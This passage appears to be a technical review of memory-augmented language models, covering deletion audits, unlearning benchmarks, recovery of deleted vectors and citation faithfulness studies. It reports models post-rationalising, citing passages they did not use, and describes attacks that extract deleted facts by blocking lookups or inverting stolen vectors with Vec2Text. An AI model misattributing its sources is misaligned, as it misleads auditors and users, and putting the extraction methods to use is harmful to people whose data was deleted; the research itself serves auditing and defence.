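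PopQA has the opposite problem. It can't reveal a large loss of knowledge, because the standard model knew little about these obscure subjects to begin with. The blocked FineWeb-Edu model scores 17.3 and the standard model 18.9, but both scores may consist largely of lucky guesses, so the small gap doesn't show that the weights have kept nearly everything.

On FactScore, the blocked models score higher than the standard ones, with 16.2 against 11.9 in the FineWeb-Edu pair. FactScore measures the share of claims that are correct, so a model can score higher by making vaguer claims, without having memorised more. Co-LMLM may have learned to write more general sentences around its lookups, but the paper does not test this explanation.

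Some knowledge stays in the weights by design. The instructions for annotating Co-LMLM's training text exclude anything an educated adult would know, so the date of the Battle of Gettysburg goes into the store, but Paris being the capital of France stays in the weights. The instructions also favour short answers that someone might type into a search engine. A long explanation of how to carry out a procedure would therefore remain mostly as ordinary text, and the model would learn it in its weights. Restricting such procedures would require different annotation rules.

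Other facts get into the weights by mistake. Feldman and colleagues checked 25 Wikipedia documents and found that their annotators had missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. At that rate, a corpus with a billion facts would contain about 26 million unmarked ones. Some of the generated questions also revealed facts from later in the document, which the paper identifies as another way for facts to enter the weights.

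The rule for failed searches makes the access control problem worse. If the hospital hid GEN-07 from visitors, a Co-LMLM might find no entry above the 0.7 threshold and would then answer a visitor with whatever its weights still held about the dose. A stricter system would refuse to answer, but it would also refuse questions about common knowledge that never went into the store.

### What readable queries cost

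With LMLM, an auditor can read both what the model looked up and what came back, which is useful when a lookup goes wrong. Zhao and colleagues print a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura in which the model looks up the relation "Joined Club Year". The database returns a club name, Kawasaki Frontale, but the model writes that Itakura joined in 2013. The year wasn't in the returned value, so it probably came from the weights. An auditor can see this from the query and the value without special tools.

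Similar mistakes are harder to trace in Co-LMLM. Asked who directed the film *The Photo*, the model first retrieved "Philip Tannura, A.S.C.", the name of a cinematographer, and then described *The Photo* as an American photographic magazine. Feldman and colleagues think the search focused on the word "photo". An auditor could not tell from a log whether the search was for a director and returned the wrong person, or was for a photographer.

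The researchers measured the drawbacks of readable queries by training a version of the model that writes its query as a plain English question. Both versions had the same number of parameters and learned from the same annotated text.

| | Vector query | Written question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 36.9 | 15.4 |
| PopQA | 50.6 | 43.2 |
| SimpleQA | 21.7 | 7.5 |
| T-REx | 54.5 | 38.5 |
| FactScore | 33.3 | 25.0 |
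| Time to form a query | 2.2 ms | 28.6 ms |

Part of the gap may be due to the models' small size. A 360-million-parameter model is not very good at writing questions, and a larger one might lose less by having to write them. The delay would probably matter less than the accuracy, though a long answer can involve dozens of lookups.

LMLM's queries are readable, but they do not fully explain its searches because the software still uses vectors to find the entry most like the query. Zhao and colleagues also tried a stricter method that let the model write only queries that exactly matched an entry, so every lookup in the log would correspond to a known key. But the largest model's FactScore fell from 31.9 to 23.5. The researchers expect the stricter method to become more competitive as databases and models grow.

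Auditors might be able to recover some of the meaning of a vector query. Co-LMLM's training places each query near a question that has the same answer, so software could search the millions of training questions for those closest to a logged vector. If the nearest ones were all about film directors, that would strongly suggest the query was too. This method would only approximate the query's meaning, and Feldman and colleagues don't report trying it.

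### From small models to large ones

The largest LMLM or Co-LMLM in these experiments has 382 million parameters. Studies at this size can show that the training method works and that a model with a store states more correct facts than a standard model trained on the same text. They can also show whether the change damages other abilities. On five multiple-choice tests of common sense and elementary science, the FineWeb-Edu Co-LMLM averaged 55.1% and its standard counterpart 55.0%. Random guessing would give 30.7%. The version trained only on Wikipedia scored slightly lower than its counterpart, 40.6% against 41.8%.

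Experiments on small models give much weaker evidence about whether facts will stay out of a large model's weights. Even the standard 360-million-parameter model, trained on Wikipedia, answers only 7.5% of TriviaQA questions, so a low score with the store blocked proves little. A large model could learn facts from the few places where the annotators missed them.

In the Co-LMLM results, adding training text had mixed effects on the share of facts that the masked loss kept out of the weights. When the team added FineWeb-Edu, the blocked model's TriviaQA score rose from 6.0 to 9.2 while the standard model's rose from 7.5 to 18.6, so the masked loss was keeping out a larger share. On T-REx, the blocked model went from 59% of the standard model's score to 66%, which suggests it was keeping out a smaller share. Two training runs are too few to establish a trend.

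Commercial chatbots also get a lot of training after pretraining, which the Co-LMLM experiments mostly leave out. The keys in its store are the model's own hidden states, so after further training the model's queries might no longer match them. Feldman and colleagues list this as an open problem. The operator could rebuild the store by running the updated model over all the text again. But any facts in the new training data would also need annotating, or the model would learn them in its weights.

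Two other projects from 2026 use larger models, but both start with a model that has already had ordinary pretraining. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) adapts Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to query YAGO, a public database of 109 million facts. It uses a masked loss like LMLM's, and its queries are readable. Each of 99 relations has its own token, so the model can't vary their wording, and an administrator could block a whole category of facts by blocking one relation.

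With its store, the 8-billion-parameter KARLA model answered 80.6% of PopQA questions correctly, against 27.3% for the original Qwen3 model. The smallest KARLA model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached 78.6%. But when Crespin and colleagues made every lookup fail, the 8-billion-parameter model still scored 27.2%, almost the same as the original, so masking the loss at this late stage had removed essentially none of the facts that PopQA tests. KARLA's training includes failed lookups in one query out of ten to teach the model to fall back on its weights.

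KARLA does show that a store can override what the weights hold. The team gave well-known and obscure subjects the facts of other subjects, so that Paris might have London's population. With the altered store, a 4-billion-parameter KARLA model gave the new answer 96.1% of the time. The same base model did so 87.3% of the time with the altered facts pasted into its prompt, and only 77.8% for the most popular subjects, where its memory of the real facts was presumably strongest. An operator could therefore use a KARLA store to correct what a large model tells people. The store would be much less useful for keeping a fact secret, because an attacker who could make the lookup fail would get the model's original answer.

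*Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (Noonan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to build their own stores. The model reads a set of documents, writes down facts as entity, relation and value, and later answers questions by looking them up. Training rewards it for writing entries that lead to correct answers. On four sets of questions, most of which require combining several facts, the larger model averaged 46.6%, slightly below the 49.0% of a similar system that searched ordinary text. After the researchers changed facts in both systems' stores, the model with the structured store did substantially better than the text-based system. As with KARLA, these models had already learned many facts in ordinary pretraining, and the method does not remove them.

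Neither project therefore tests whether pretraining with a masked loss would keep facts out of a model with billions of parameters. A direct test would be to train an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch with the masked loss, train a standard model on the same text, and compare their answers with the store blocked. Including invented facts in the training text would help to separate memory from guessing, because a model that had not memorised an invented date would be very unlikely to guess it.

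## Deletion tests: does removing an entry remove the fact?

If the store holds a model's only copy of a fact, deleting the entry should leave the model unable to state it. Both LMLM teams tested this with a benchmark for unlearning, which means removing specified knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

### The TOFU benchmark

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. A model can know about these authors only from TOFU's training data. In the version the LMLM teams used, a model learns all 4,000 answers and then has to forget the 5% that cover ten of the authors.

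Researchers compare the result with a "retain model", which learned only the other 3,800 answers. Forget quality measures how similarly the two models behave on questions about the ten authors. It is the p-value of a statistical test, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models behave alike. A model passes if the p-value is above 0.05. A model that reveals nothing about the ten authors can still fail if it behaves differently from the retain model. For example, when asked where one of them was born, the retain model might guess a plausible city, while the other model replies with gibberish.

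A second score, model utility, measures how well the model still answers questions about real authors, general facts and the remaining invented authors. It combines the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, the probability the model gives to correct answers, and how strongly it favors correct answers over wrong ones.

Zhao and colleagues compared their LMLM with Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a leading method that trains a model away from the answers it has to forget. NPO reduced utility and damaged the model's knowledge of authors it was supposed to remember. For the LMLM, they deleted the ten authors' entries from the database. The model passed the forgetting test and its utility did not fall. Feldman and colleagues got the same result with a 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM, while NPO again reduced the utility of an ordinary model of that size.

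Zhao and colleagues built the LMLM for this test from Llama 3.2, an ordinary one-billion-parameter model from Meta, instead of using one they had pretrained from scratch. They taught it to use lookups, then trained it on TOFU with the masked loss. The authors described in TOFU are invented, so Llama could not have learned about them earlier. The result shows that the masked loss can keep new facts out of the weights during a short round of training, but deleting entries would not remove the facts Llama had learned before.

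The scores are also not fully comparable. Zhao and colleagues warn that they calculated the LMLM's probability-based scores on text containing lookups, but NPO's on ordinary text. Only the word-overlap scores can be compared directly.

A pass is also weak evidence about any single fact. If a model leaked two of the 200 answers it was supposed to forget, its results would probably look much like the retain model's. Someone who asks a company to delete their home address wants to know whether that address is gone, which an average over 200 questions can't show.

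### Auditing one fact at a time

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested deletions individually on the released 382-million-parameter LMLM. They asked the same question in three conditions:

- **FULL:** the fact is in the database and retrieval works.
- **DEL-ON:** the auditors have deleted the fact, but retrieval still works.
- **DEL-OFF:** the auditors have deleted the fact and switched retrieval off.

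Call the fact *f* and its correct answer *o*, and write *Y*(*f*, DEL-ON) for the model's answer in the DEL-ON condition. Raeesi and Roed define parametric leakage as

*L*(*f*) = 1 if *Y*(*f*, DEL-OFF) = *o*, and 0 otherwise.

A leaked fact is one that the model can still state from its weights. They define retrieval-mediated correctness as

*R*(*f*) = 1 if *Y*(*f*, DEL-ON) = *o* and *Y*(*f*, DEL-OFF) ≠ *o*, and 0 otherwise.

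Here the model answers correctly only when it can search what remains in the database. Averaging *L* and *R* over many facts gives the two rates.

The audit used facts from the released LMLM database and from 12 small databases that Raeesi and Roed built about countries, politicians and sports. Each topic had four versions, designed to give a deleted fact different ways to persist. For each deletion, they removed the entry and every other entry whose subject, relation and value all matched it under a list of aliases. For instance, deleting a fact about the United States would also delete the same fact filed under "USA".

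The deletion tests covered 2,038 facts, each with six styles of prompt, for a total of 12,228 tests. The styles included direct questions, paraphrased questions and unfinished sentences such as "Geri Halliwell is famous for". Prompt style made a large difference to accuracy with the database intact, but little after deletion.

| Database | What it contains | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion (*L* + *R*) |
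| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released LMLM | Facts from Wikipedia | About 46% | 0.7% |
| Base | Each fact once | About 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | Each fact under alternative names | About 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision | Base, plus similar entries with different answers | About 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | Base, plus differently worded entries with the same answer | About 33% | 13.6% |

Parametric leakage was only 0.11%, or about 14 of the 12,228 tests. Nearly all the surviving answers came from other entries in the database.

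One of the Noise databases contains two entries that lead to the capital of the United States:

- (United States, Capital) → Washington, D.C.
- (Government of United States, Seat of Government) → Washington, D.C.

The auditors deleted the entry whose subject was the United States. A second entry, whose subject was the U.S. government, stayed because the alias list did not treat the two as equivalent. When the auditors asked for the capital, the search found the second entry and the model answered "Washington, D.C."

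In the Collision database, the nearest surviving entry was (United States, Largest City) → New York City, and the model gave New York City as the capital. This counts as successful forgetting because the model no longer gives the deleted answer. But the user gets a confident wrong answer, which could be worse than the original fact if the question were about a drug dose.

Raeesi and Roed also counted "retrieval artifacts", correct answers for which none of the retrieved entries was equivalent to the deleted one. The rate of these artifacts almost exactly matched the rate of retrieval-mediated correctness. They prove that the two rates must be equal for any fact that has not leaked, provided that the deletion removed every equivalent entry. The match therefore confirms that they deleted everything on their alias list, but it can't show that the list was complete.

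The averages make deletion look more effective than it sometimes was. In three of the 12 custom databases, the model answered at most about 1% of questions correctly even before deletion, so there was almost no knowledge to remove. One of these was the Noise database on politicians, which lowers the 13.6% average. In the Noise database on countries, 23% to 46% of answers survived deletion, depending on the prompt style. On direct questions, the model's word-overlap score fell from about 63% to 47%, a loss of only about a quarter.

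The 0.7% for the released database is more encouraging, but it comes from only 100 facts. Raeesi and Roed list an audit of the full database as future work, which suggests they used only part of it. The full database has many wordings of each relation, so it probably offers more ways to recover a deleted fact.

### Whether the leakage figure is too low

Two of the audit's settings affect its results. The first applies when a search finds no entry that meets the 0.6 cut-off. The audit's software then searches again without the cut-off and returns the nearest entry, however distant, whereas Zhao and colleagues' software returns "unknown". Most of the custom databases held only 100 to 240 facts, so the nearest entry could be a poor match. Returning "unknown" might have prevented some of the surviving answers and some of the confusions like New York City. Raeesi and Roed don't report how many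 of the retrieved entries fell below 0.6, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The second setting is how the audit switches retrieval off. In Raeesi and Roed's example of a leaked fact, the lookup returns "unknown" and the model answers anyway. If DEL-OFF generally works this way, it is a poor test of what the weights hold. An LMLM learns to copy whatever a lookup returns, so it may repeat "unknown" or write something unrelated even if it could have stated the fact unaided. Zhao and colleagues say they never trained the model to handle failed lookups. The audit also raises the probability of the tokens that start a lookup, which would make the model even less likely to answer directly.

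By contrast, when Feldman and colleagues blocked Co-LMLM's lookup tokens, the model had to write its answers as ordinary text. Its T-REx scores were then roughly 200 to 300 times the audit's 0.11%, though lucky guesses inflated them.

The scoring also lowers the audit's leakage figure, because an answer counted as leakage only if it matched the expected one exactly. If the expected answer to a question about the capital was "Paris", the reply "Paris, the largest city in France" would not count. Raeesi and Roed also report how much of the expected answer appeared anywhere in the reply. For the Base database on countries, with unfinished sentences as prompts and retrieval off, the replies contained on average 18% of the expected words, yet the leakage rate was zero. Only 4% of the words in those replies were correct, so the model wrote much more than the answer.

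Some of this overlap must be accidental, since common words turn up in many replies, but it still sets an upper limit on leakage. Weighted across all 12,228 tests, the replies contained about 3.8% of the expected words, so at most 3.8% of them can have contained the whole expected answer. A more lenient scoring rule would therefore put leakage between 0.11%, the published figure, and 3.8%, which is still low but about 35 times as high.

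The two tests probably measure different things, and they suit different threats. Someone using a company's chatbot can't control its lookups, so the relevant test is how the model responds when a lookup fails. But a person who has downloaded the weights can block the lookup tokens, as Feldman and colleagues did, and collect whatever the model then writes. The audit's 0.11% is weak evidence that deletion protects against this second threat.

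Co-LMLM falls back on its weights after a failed lookup, so even an ordinary chatbot user could get it to state a fact that its weights retain. A useful next experiment would run TOFU with lookups blocked and check each reply for the invented fact.

### Deleted entries that stay on the disk

So far "deleted" has meant that a search can no longer return the entry, but the data may still be in the file. Many vector databases use an index called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a graph that links each vector to its near neighbours so that searches can move quickly towards the best match. Removing a vector would break some of those links. To avoid repairing the graph each time, the software marks the vector as deleted and hides it from results, a practice called soft deletion.

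Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, examined what an intruder with direct access to the storage files could recover after a soft deletion. An intruder might get that access through a misconfigured cloud account or a stolen backup. They put 5,000 Wikipedia passages into ChromaDB, a popular vector database, and deleted 500 through its normal interface. The interface then returned nothing for those passages, but the researchers extracted all 500 vectors from the index file, essentially unchanged. The HNSW index they tested in FAISS, a widely used search library, has no delete function. They couldn't read the file format of a third system, Weaviate, but inferred from the growth of its files after deletion that the vectors remained.

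The intruder still has to turn the vectors back into text. Chakraborttii and colleagues used Vec2Text, a model that guesses a text, compares the guess's vector with the stolen one and corrects the guess. How much it recovered depended heavily on the kind of text:

| Deleted data | What Vec2Text recovered |
| --- | --- |
| 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people | 25.5% of people's names, 46.4% of places |
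| 1,000 synthetic clinical records | 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, 3.4% of drugs, no dates of birth |
| 100 real intensive-care records | Almost nothing |

Names and places were recovered far more often than exact details. In the hospital example, an intruder who recovered the vector for GEN-07 might learn that the entry was about an antibiotic without getting the dose.

The result for real clinical records is less reassuring than it looks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 studies of defences for RAG systems, that a low recovery score may only mean that the attack was weak. Vec2Text had been trained on text resembling Wikipedia and handled medical shorthand badly. After Chakraborttii and colleagues trained it on medical notes and improved its search for wordings, its score rose from below 0.01 to 0.23 (1 is a perfect match), slightly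 above its 0.21 on Wikipedia passages. Someone who steals the stored vectors today could therefore read them with a better attack in a few years.

Rebuilding the index from the remaining entries removes the deleted vectors from the live file but not from earlier copies. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the deleted vectors and then destroying the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors and reduced recovery to zero. The method also produces a signed record of the deletion, which an auditor could check. But an intruder who had copied the vectors before the encryption could still read them, so old backups remain a problem. The operator also has to destroy the key properly, because an ordinary delete command in SQLite, a common database program, leaves the key's data recoverable from the file.

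These experiments cover only HNSW indexes. Co-LMLM's store uses a different kind of index, which groups and compresses vectors without linking them in a graph, so its operators would need to test what a deletion leaves behind. They would also need to check whether the readable text stored with each vector remains, since an intruder could read it without Vec2Text.

### What a deletion procedure would have to cover

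A person or regulator who asks for deletion usually wants a fact removed, but database software deletes records. Tavakoli and Sanderson (2026), in *Deletion Isn’t Enough*, point out that a RAG system can remove the right documents, appear compliant and still state the revoked fact in its answers. If the hospital decided that its assistant must no longer reveal the gentamicin dose to anyone, deleting GEN-07 would be the first of several steps.

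1. Find the other entries that give the dose. Some will use other wordings or a brand name. Some will only imply it: a case report in which a 70 kg patient received 350 mg gives away 5 mg per kg. Raeesi and Roed excluded questions that require combining facts, so their survival rates don't cover this case. They suggest also deleting every entry whose vector lies within a set distance of the target. A wide distance would catch more paraphrases, but it would also delete harmless neighbours, such as the entry on what gentamicin treats. They also suggest storing each fact once, with its aliases as pointers to that record, which would make later deletions easier.

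2. Decide what the assistant does when a lookup fails. Returning the nearest entry might give a nurse the dose of a different antibiotic, and falling back on the weights might reveal the deleted one. For this question, a refusal is safer.

3. Clear the remaining copies. These include the vectors, the text, saved answers and backups. They also include the retrieval log, because record 50213 contains the full text of GEN-07 and the answer that the nurse received. The hospital could log only entry numbers from the start, but then an auditor investigating a wrong dose could not see what the assistant had read. A compromise would be to keep the full text in a separate, encrypted log with a short retention period.

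4. Test the system by asking for the dose in many different ways, first with retrieval working and then with lookups blocked. The tests with retrieval working would reveal paraphrases that the search for other entries had missed. The tests with lookups blocked would show whether the weights hold the dose, which is likely if the assistant is an ordinary RAG system, since gentamicin doses appear in many public medical texts. In that case no amount of deleting from the store would be enough. The hospital would need an unlearning method such as NPO, with the risk of damaging the model's other knowledge, or a model whose developers had confined such knowledge to a removable part of the weights.

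## Citation tests: does the record show what the answer used?

If the hospital's model learned gentamicin doses from public medical texts, the dose is in both the weights and the store, which complicates attribution as well as deletion. The dose in the nurse's answer may have come from GEN-07, or the model may have produced it from its weights and attached a matching citation.

An auditor has to distinguish between what the system retrieved, what the model cited, and what caused the answer. A retrieval log records what was retrieved, and the answer itself contains the citations. Commercial providers' citation logs show at most what was retrieved and cited. Whether an auditor can establish the cause depends on how the store's contents enter the model's calculation.

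### Exact shares in a kNN-LM

SILO's token-by-token retrieval method comes from Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*. They named it kNN-LM, after the *k* nearest neighbours that it looks up. The *k* entries closest to the current text *x* each vote for the token that came next in their passage. A vote is proportional to exp(−distance), and the votes add up to 1. The total vote for a token *y* is p_kNN(*y* | *x*). The system mixes it with the network's own prediction, p_LM(*y* | *x*), as SILO does, except that λ is now the store's part of the mixture:

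p(*y* | *x*) = λ p_kNN(*y* | *x*) + (1 − λ) p_LM(*y* | *x*)

In this invented example, the text so far is "The adult dose of gentamicin in mg per kg is", λ is 0.25, and the search uses only three neighbours. The network alone gives "5" a probability of 0.10.

| Source | Next token | Distance | Vote | Adds to the probability of "5" | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GEN-07 | 5 | 1 | 0.576 | 0.144 | 53% |
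| A case report | 5 | 2 | 0.212 | 0.053 | 19% |
| An entry on amikacin | 15 | 2 | 0.212 | 0 | 0% |
| The network's weights | | | | 0.075 | 28% |
| Total | | | | 0.272 | 100% |

These shares are exact, because the final probability is a sum with one term per source. A real log would be longer. Khandelwal and colleagues used 1,024 neighbours for every token. Their best λ was 0.25 for text like the model's training data and 0.65 for a different kind of text.

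A source's share can differ from the effect of removing it. If the hospital deleted GEN-07, its vote would go to the other two entries, and the probability of "5" would fall by only about a quarter, to 0.20, even though GEN-07 had a 53% share. An auditor can also calculate this without running the network again.

The shares also cover only one token at a time, given the words before it. The network's weights determine which entries count as close, because they produce the vectors. In the main experiment, the store contained the model's own training text, so some of the network's 28% could come from the same documents. Min and colleagues avoided this in SILO by keeping the stored text out of training.

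RAG has no such sum. The retrieved passages enter the network as text, and every layer combines them with the question and the information stored in the weights. The network outputs a single probability, with no separate term for GEN-07. To find out what caused an answer, researchers have to change the input and see whether the answer or the citation changes.

### The planting probe

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A model post-rationalises when it answers from its weights and then finds a document that supports the answer. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany might cite a document that says so, or even one about Berlin's nightlife.

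The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for RAG. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The phrase alone adds no information, so a model that cites documents for their content should ignore it.

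Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document came from an unrelated search, in 57% when it was relevant but the first answer had not cited it, and in 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

Based on the highest figure, the paper's abstract states that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, and people usually quote the result this way. But the experiment measured how often one model cited text planted as bait, not how many of its ordinary citations were unfaithful. The percentages also exclude reruns in which the model did not repeat the original phrase. It repeated the phrase in 63% to 70% of reruns, so the 57% would be roughly 36% to 40% of all reruns.

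Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe with a control. They gave their base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, five passages per question and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They then took the four consecutive words with the most letters from a sentence in the answer and copied them onto the end of a passage that the sentence had not cited.

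In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" onto the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, even though the article on Ledger was still among the passages.

To score a rerun, software finds the new sentence with the most words in common with the old one and checks whether it cites the altered passage. The attributable rate is the difference between two probabilities:

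Attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

The second term is the no-planting control. It matters because a model might sometimes cite the passage anyway. For relevant but uncited passages, the control has to be zero. Taking the four words out restores the original input exactly, the model always gives the same output for the same input, and the researchers chose the passage because that output had not cited it. The attributable rates in percent were:

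| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The base model's citation followed the planted words for about one sentence in seven on Natural Questions and HAGRID, and one in 34 on RAGTruth. RAGTruth uses web pages instead of Wikipedia and has longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference lowers the rate. Because the rate varies this much between sets of questions, a rate from one set shouldn't be treated as a property of the model.

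For passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence, the control overturns the apparent evidence of post-rationalisation. Counting a citation of the passage anywhere in the new answer gives raw rates of 79% to 90%, but the rate with nothing planted is 100%, because the researchers chose these passages for being cited already. On Natural Questions, all 69 answers cited the passage before planting and 58 did so afterwards, so the attributable rate is minus 16 points. Counting only citations attached to the matching sentence gives a usable attributable rate of 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues' 55% would be inflated in the same way to the extent that it included citations attached to other statements.

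The control does not explain why the main rate fell from 57% to 14%, since the control rate was zero there. The studies differ in model, planted phrase, citation format and scoring, any of which could account for the gap.

### Training for correct answers

Other teams trained the agents Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search from the same base model by reinforcement learning. During training, the model tries many answers, and a program rewards it when the final answer matches a reference. The agents learn to search and reason over several steps, so they might also learn to cite what they used.

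Search-R1 and ReSearch were statistically indistinguishable from the base model on all four question sets. R-Search was slightly worse on all four, but only the 3-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a 7-point change, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

Khan and Bhuyan attribute this to the reward, which does not depend on citations. An agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still receives the full reward. They propose adding the planting probe to training and penalising the agent whenever its citation follows the planted words.

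The test turned off the agents' search so that every model saw the same passages, but agents that choose their own sources might cite them differently. The agents had also been trained in a different format, and Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model.

It is also unclear what the probe measures. After planting, the passage does contain the words, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and have not checked a sample by hand. A citation that moves also doesn't show that the answer came from the weights, because the model may have read about Ledger in the right article and then labelled the sentence wrongly. Either way the citation is a poor guide to the source, but restricting the right article would have changed the answer only if the model had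 taken the answer from it.

### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the parts that produce a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document that answered it ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with a similar sentence about something else. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a method called activation patching, and measured how much more or less likely the model became to write an opening bracket instead of a full stop.

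The model begins by matching names. Its first layer modifies the representation of "Uganda" in the document, which affects the representation of "Uganda" in the question. Changing the values at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both runs. Many components in layers 10 to 20 then contribute, and disrupting just one could remove more than 60% of the tendency to cite. The representation of the answer was not among the parts that affected citation most.

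The researchers could also change citations without much effect on answers. Amplifying by 20% the components that favour citing restored more than 90% of missing citations, with negligible effect on whether the answer was right. Weakening the components that citing depends on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can run alongside answering as a separate process based on shallow cues. That would explain why the citation moved to the Batman cartoon once the cartoon's summary contained Ledger's name.

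The experiment was likely to find name-matching, however, because the irrelevant sentences kept the same type of fact and changed the names. A document about Uganda's currency would have been a harder test, since the name would match but the document wouldn't give the capital. The detailed analysis also covers only one model and one sentence pattern.

### Removing documents and changing them

*ContextCite* (2024) describes a version of the removal test from section 2 that scores many pieces of text, usually sentences, at once. As *SelfCite* (2025) explains, the software removes random sets of sentences, measures the probability of the original answer each time, and fits a simple model to the results:

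log[ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

In this formula, *p* is the probability of the original answer, *v*₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if not, and *w*₁ is that sentence's score. In the earlier example, GEN-07's score would be about 6.8 if removing it cut the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.02, but about 0.4 if the probability fell to 0.93. Random removal sometimes takes out two duplicates together, which removing one at a time never does. But because the formula adds the scores, it can't fully represent a case where either of two entries would have been enough on its own.

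Asking the model which document mattered is much less reliable. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with about nine web documents for each. On 200 of them, Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its decision most if removed, then removed each one in turn to check. The model named the right document 26% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Some misses may have been near-ties between documents, since the documents changed this model's answer on only 12% of the questions in the full set.

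Naphade also found that paraphrases of one opposing document changed models' answers 6 to 12 percentage points more often than distinct opposing documents did. This makes it more important to remove duplicates together.

Removing an entry is also a weak test when the model's weights hold the same fact. If the nurse gets the same answer after GEN-07 is removed, the model did not need the entry, but it may still have read the dose there the first time. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) therefore changed the passages instead of removing them. They took a date or other value from the model's answer, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gives the false value, it has used the passages. If it repeats the true value, it has answered from its weights.

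The tests covered five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, drew 1.2% of its answers from its weights, and the largest, with 14 billion, drew 13.3%. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from the weights carried a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages.

These rates depend on how the researchers changed the passages. The largest Qwen model's rate was 8.5% when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 17.6% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years, presumably because those dates were less plausible to the model. In an earlier version, the researchers left the passages' titles unchanged, which roughly doubled the rates. The largest Qwen model also flagged the tampering in about a quarter of cases by giving the false value, adding the true one and writing that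 the source seemed wrong. The researchers counted these answers as coming from the passages. Without them, the model's rate would be 20%.

A common way to check citations is to have a second model judge whether a passage supports a claim. Abbas and colleagues found that such checks did not reveal whether an answer came from the model's weights or from the passages. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen answer from the weights above a randomly chosen one from the passages, where guessing gives 0.5. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, checking the cited passage scored 0.53.

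They attribute this to the model choosing citations that agree with what it has written. That explains ordinary use well, where a true answer from the weights agrees with a true passage. It fits their experiment less well, because the altered passages no longer contained the true value. A checker that read dates carefully should have detected the mismatch, but the four checking models they tried evidently did not.

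Removing one passage at a time scored only 0.54 to 0.67. The best method compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the token in dispute, and averaged 0.79. Even this method is of little practical use when few answers come from the weights. If 80 of 1,000 answers did, and a detector of about this quality caught 55 of them but wrongly flagged 230 others, about four out of five warnings would be false. Abbas and colleagues also caution that the method measures what the model knew, which isn't necessarily what it used.

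The hospital should remove GEN-07 to test whether hiding the entry would keep the dose from a visitor. Changing the entry instead shows whether the model reads the dose from it when it is there, and so whether a correction would reach the nurse.

### When the store and the weights disagree

Corrections usually reach the user, though less reliably for well-known facts. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a false sentence about a film, book or other subject and then asked about it. In one condition, the model saw only the false sentence and the question; in another, it had already answered the question earlier in the conversation; in a third, it was told to use its own knowledge and not the document. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in percent.

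| Model | False sentence alone, well-known subjects | After answering, well-known subjects | Told to use own knowledge, all subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed the document essentially every time. For obscure subjects, Claude and GPT-5.5 accepted the false sentence about 95% of the time even after giving their own answer. DeepSeek's figure after answering is low partly because a quarter of its replies in that condition gave neither answer.

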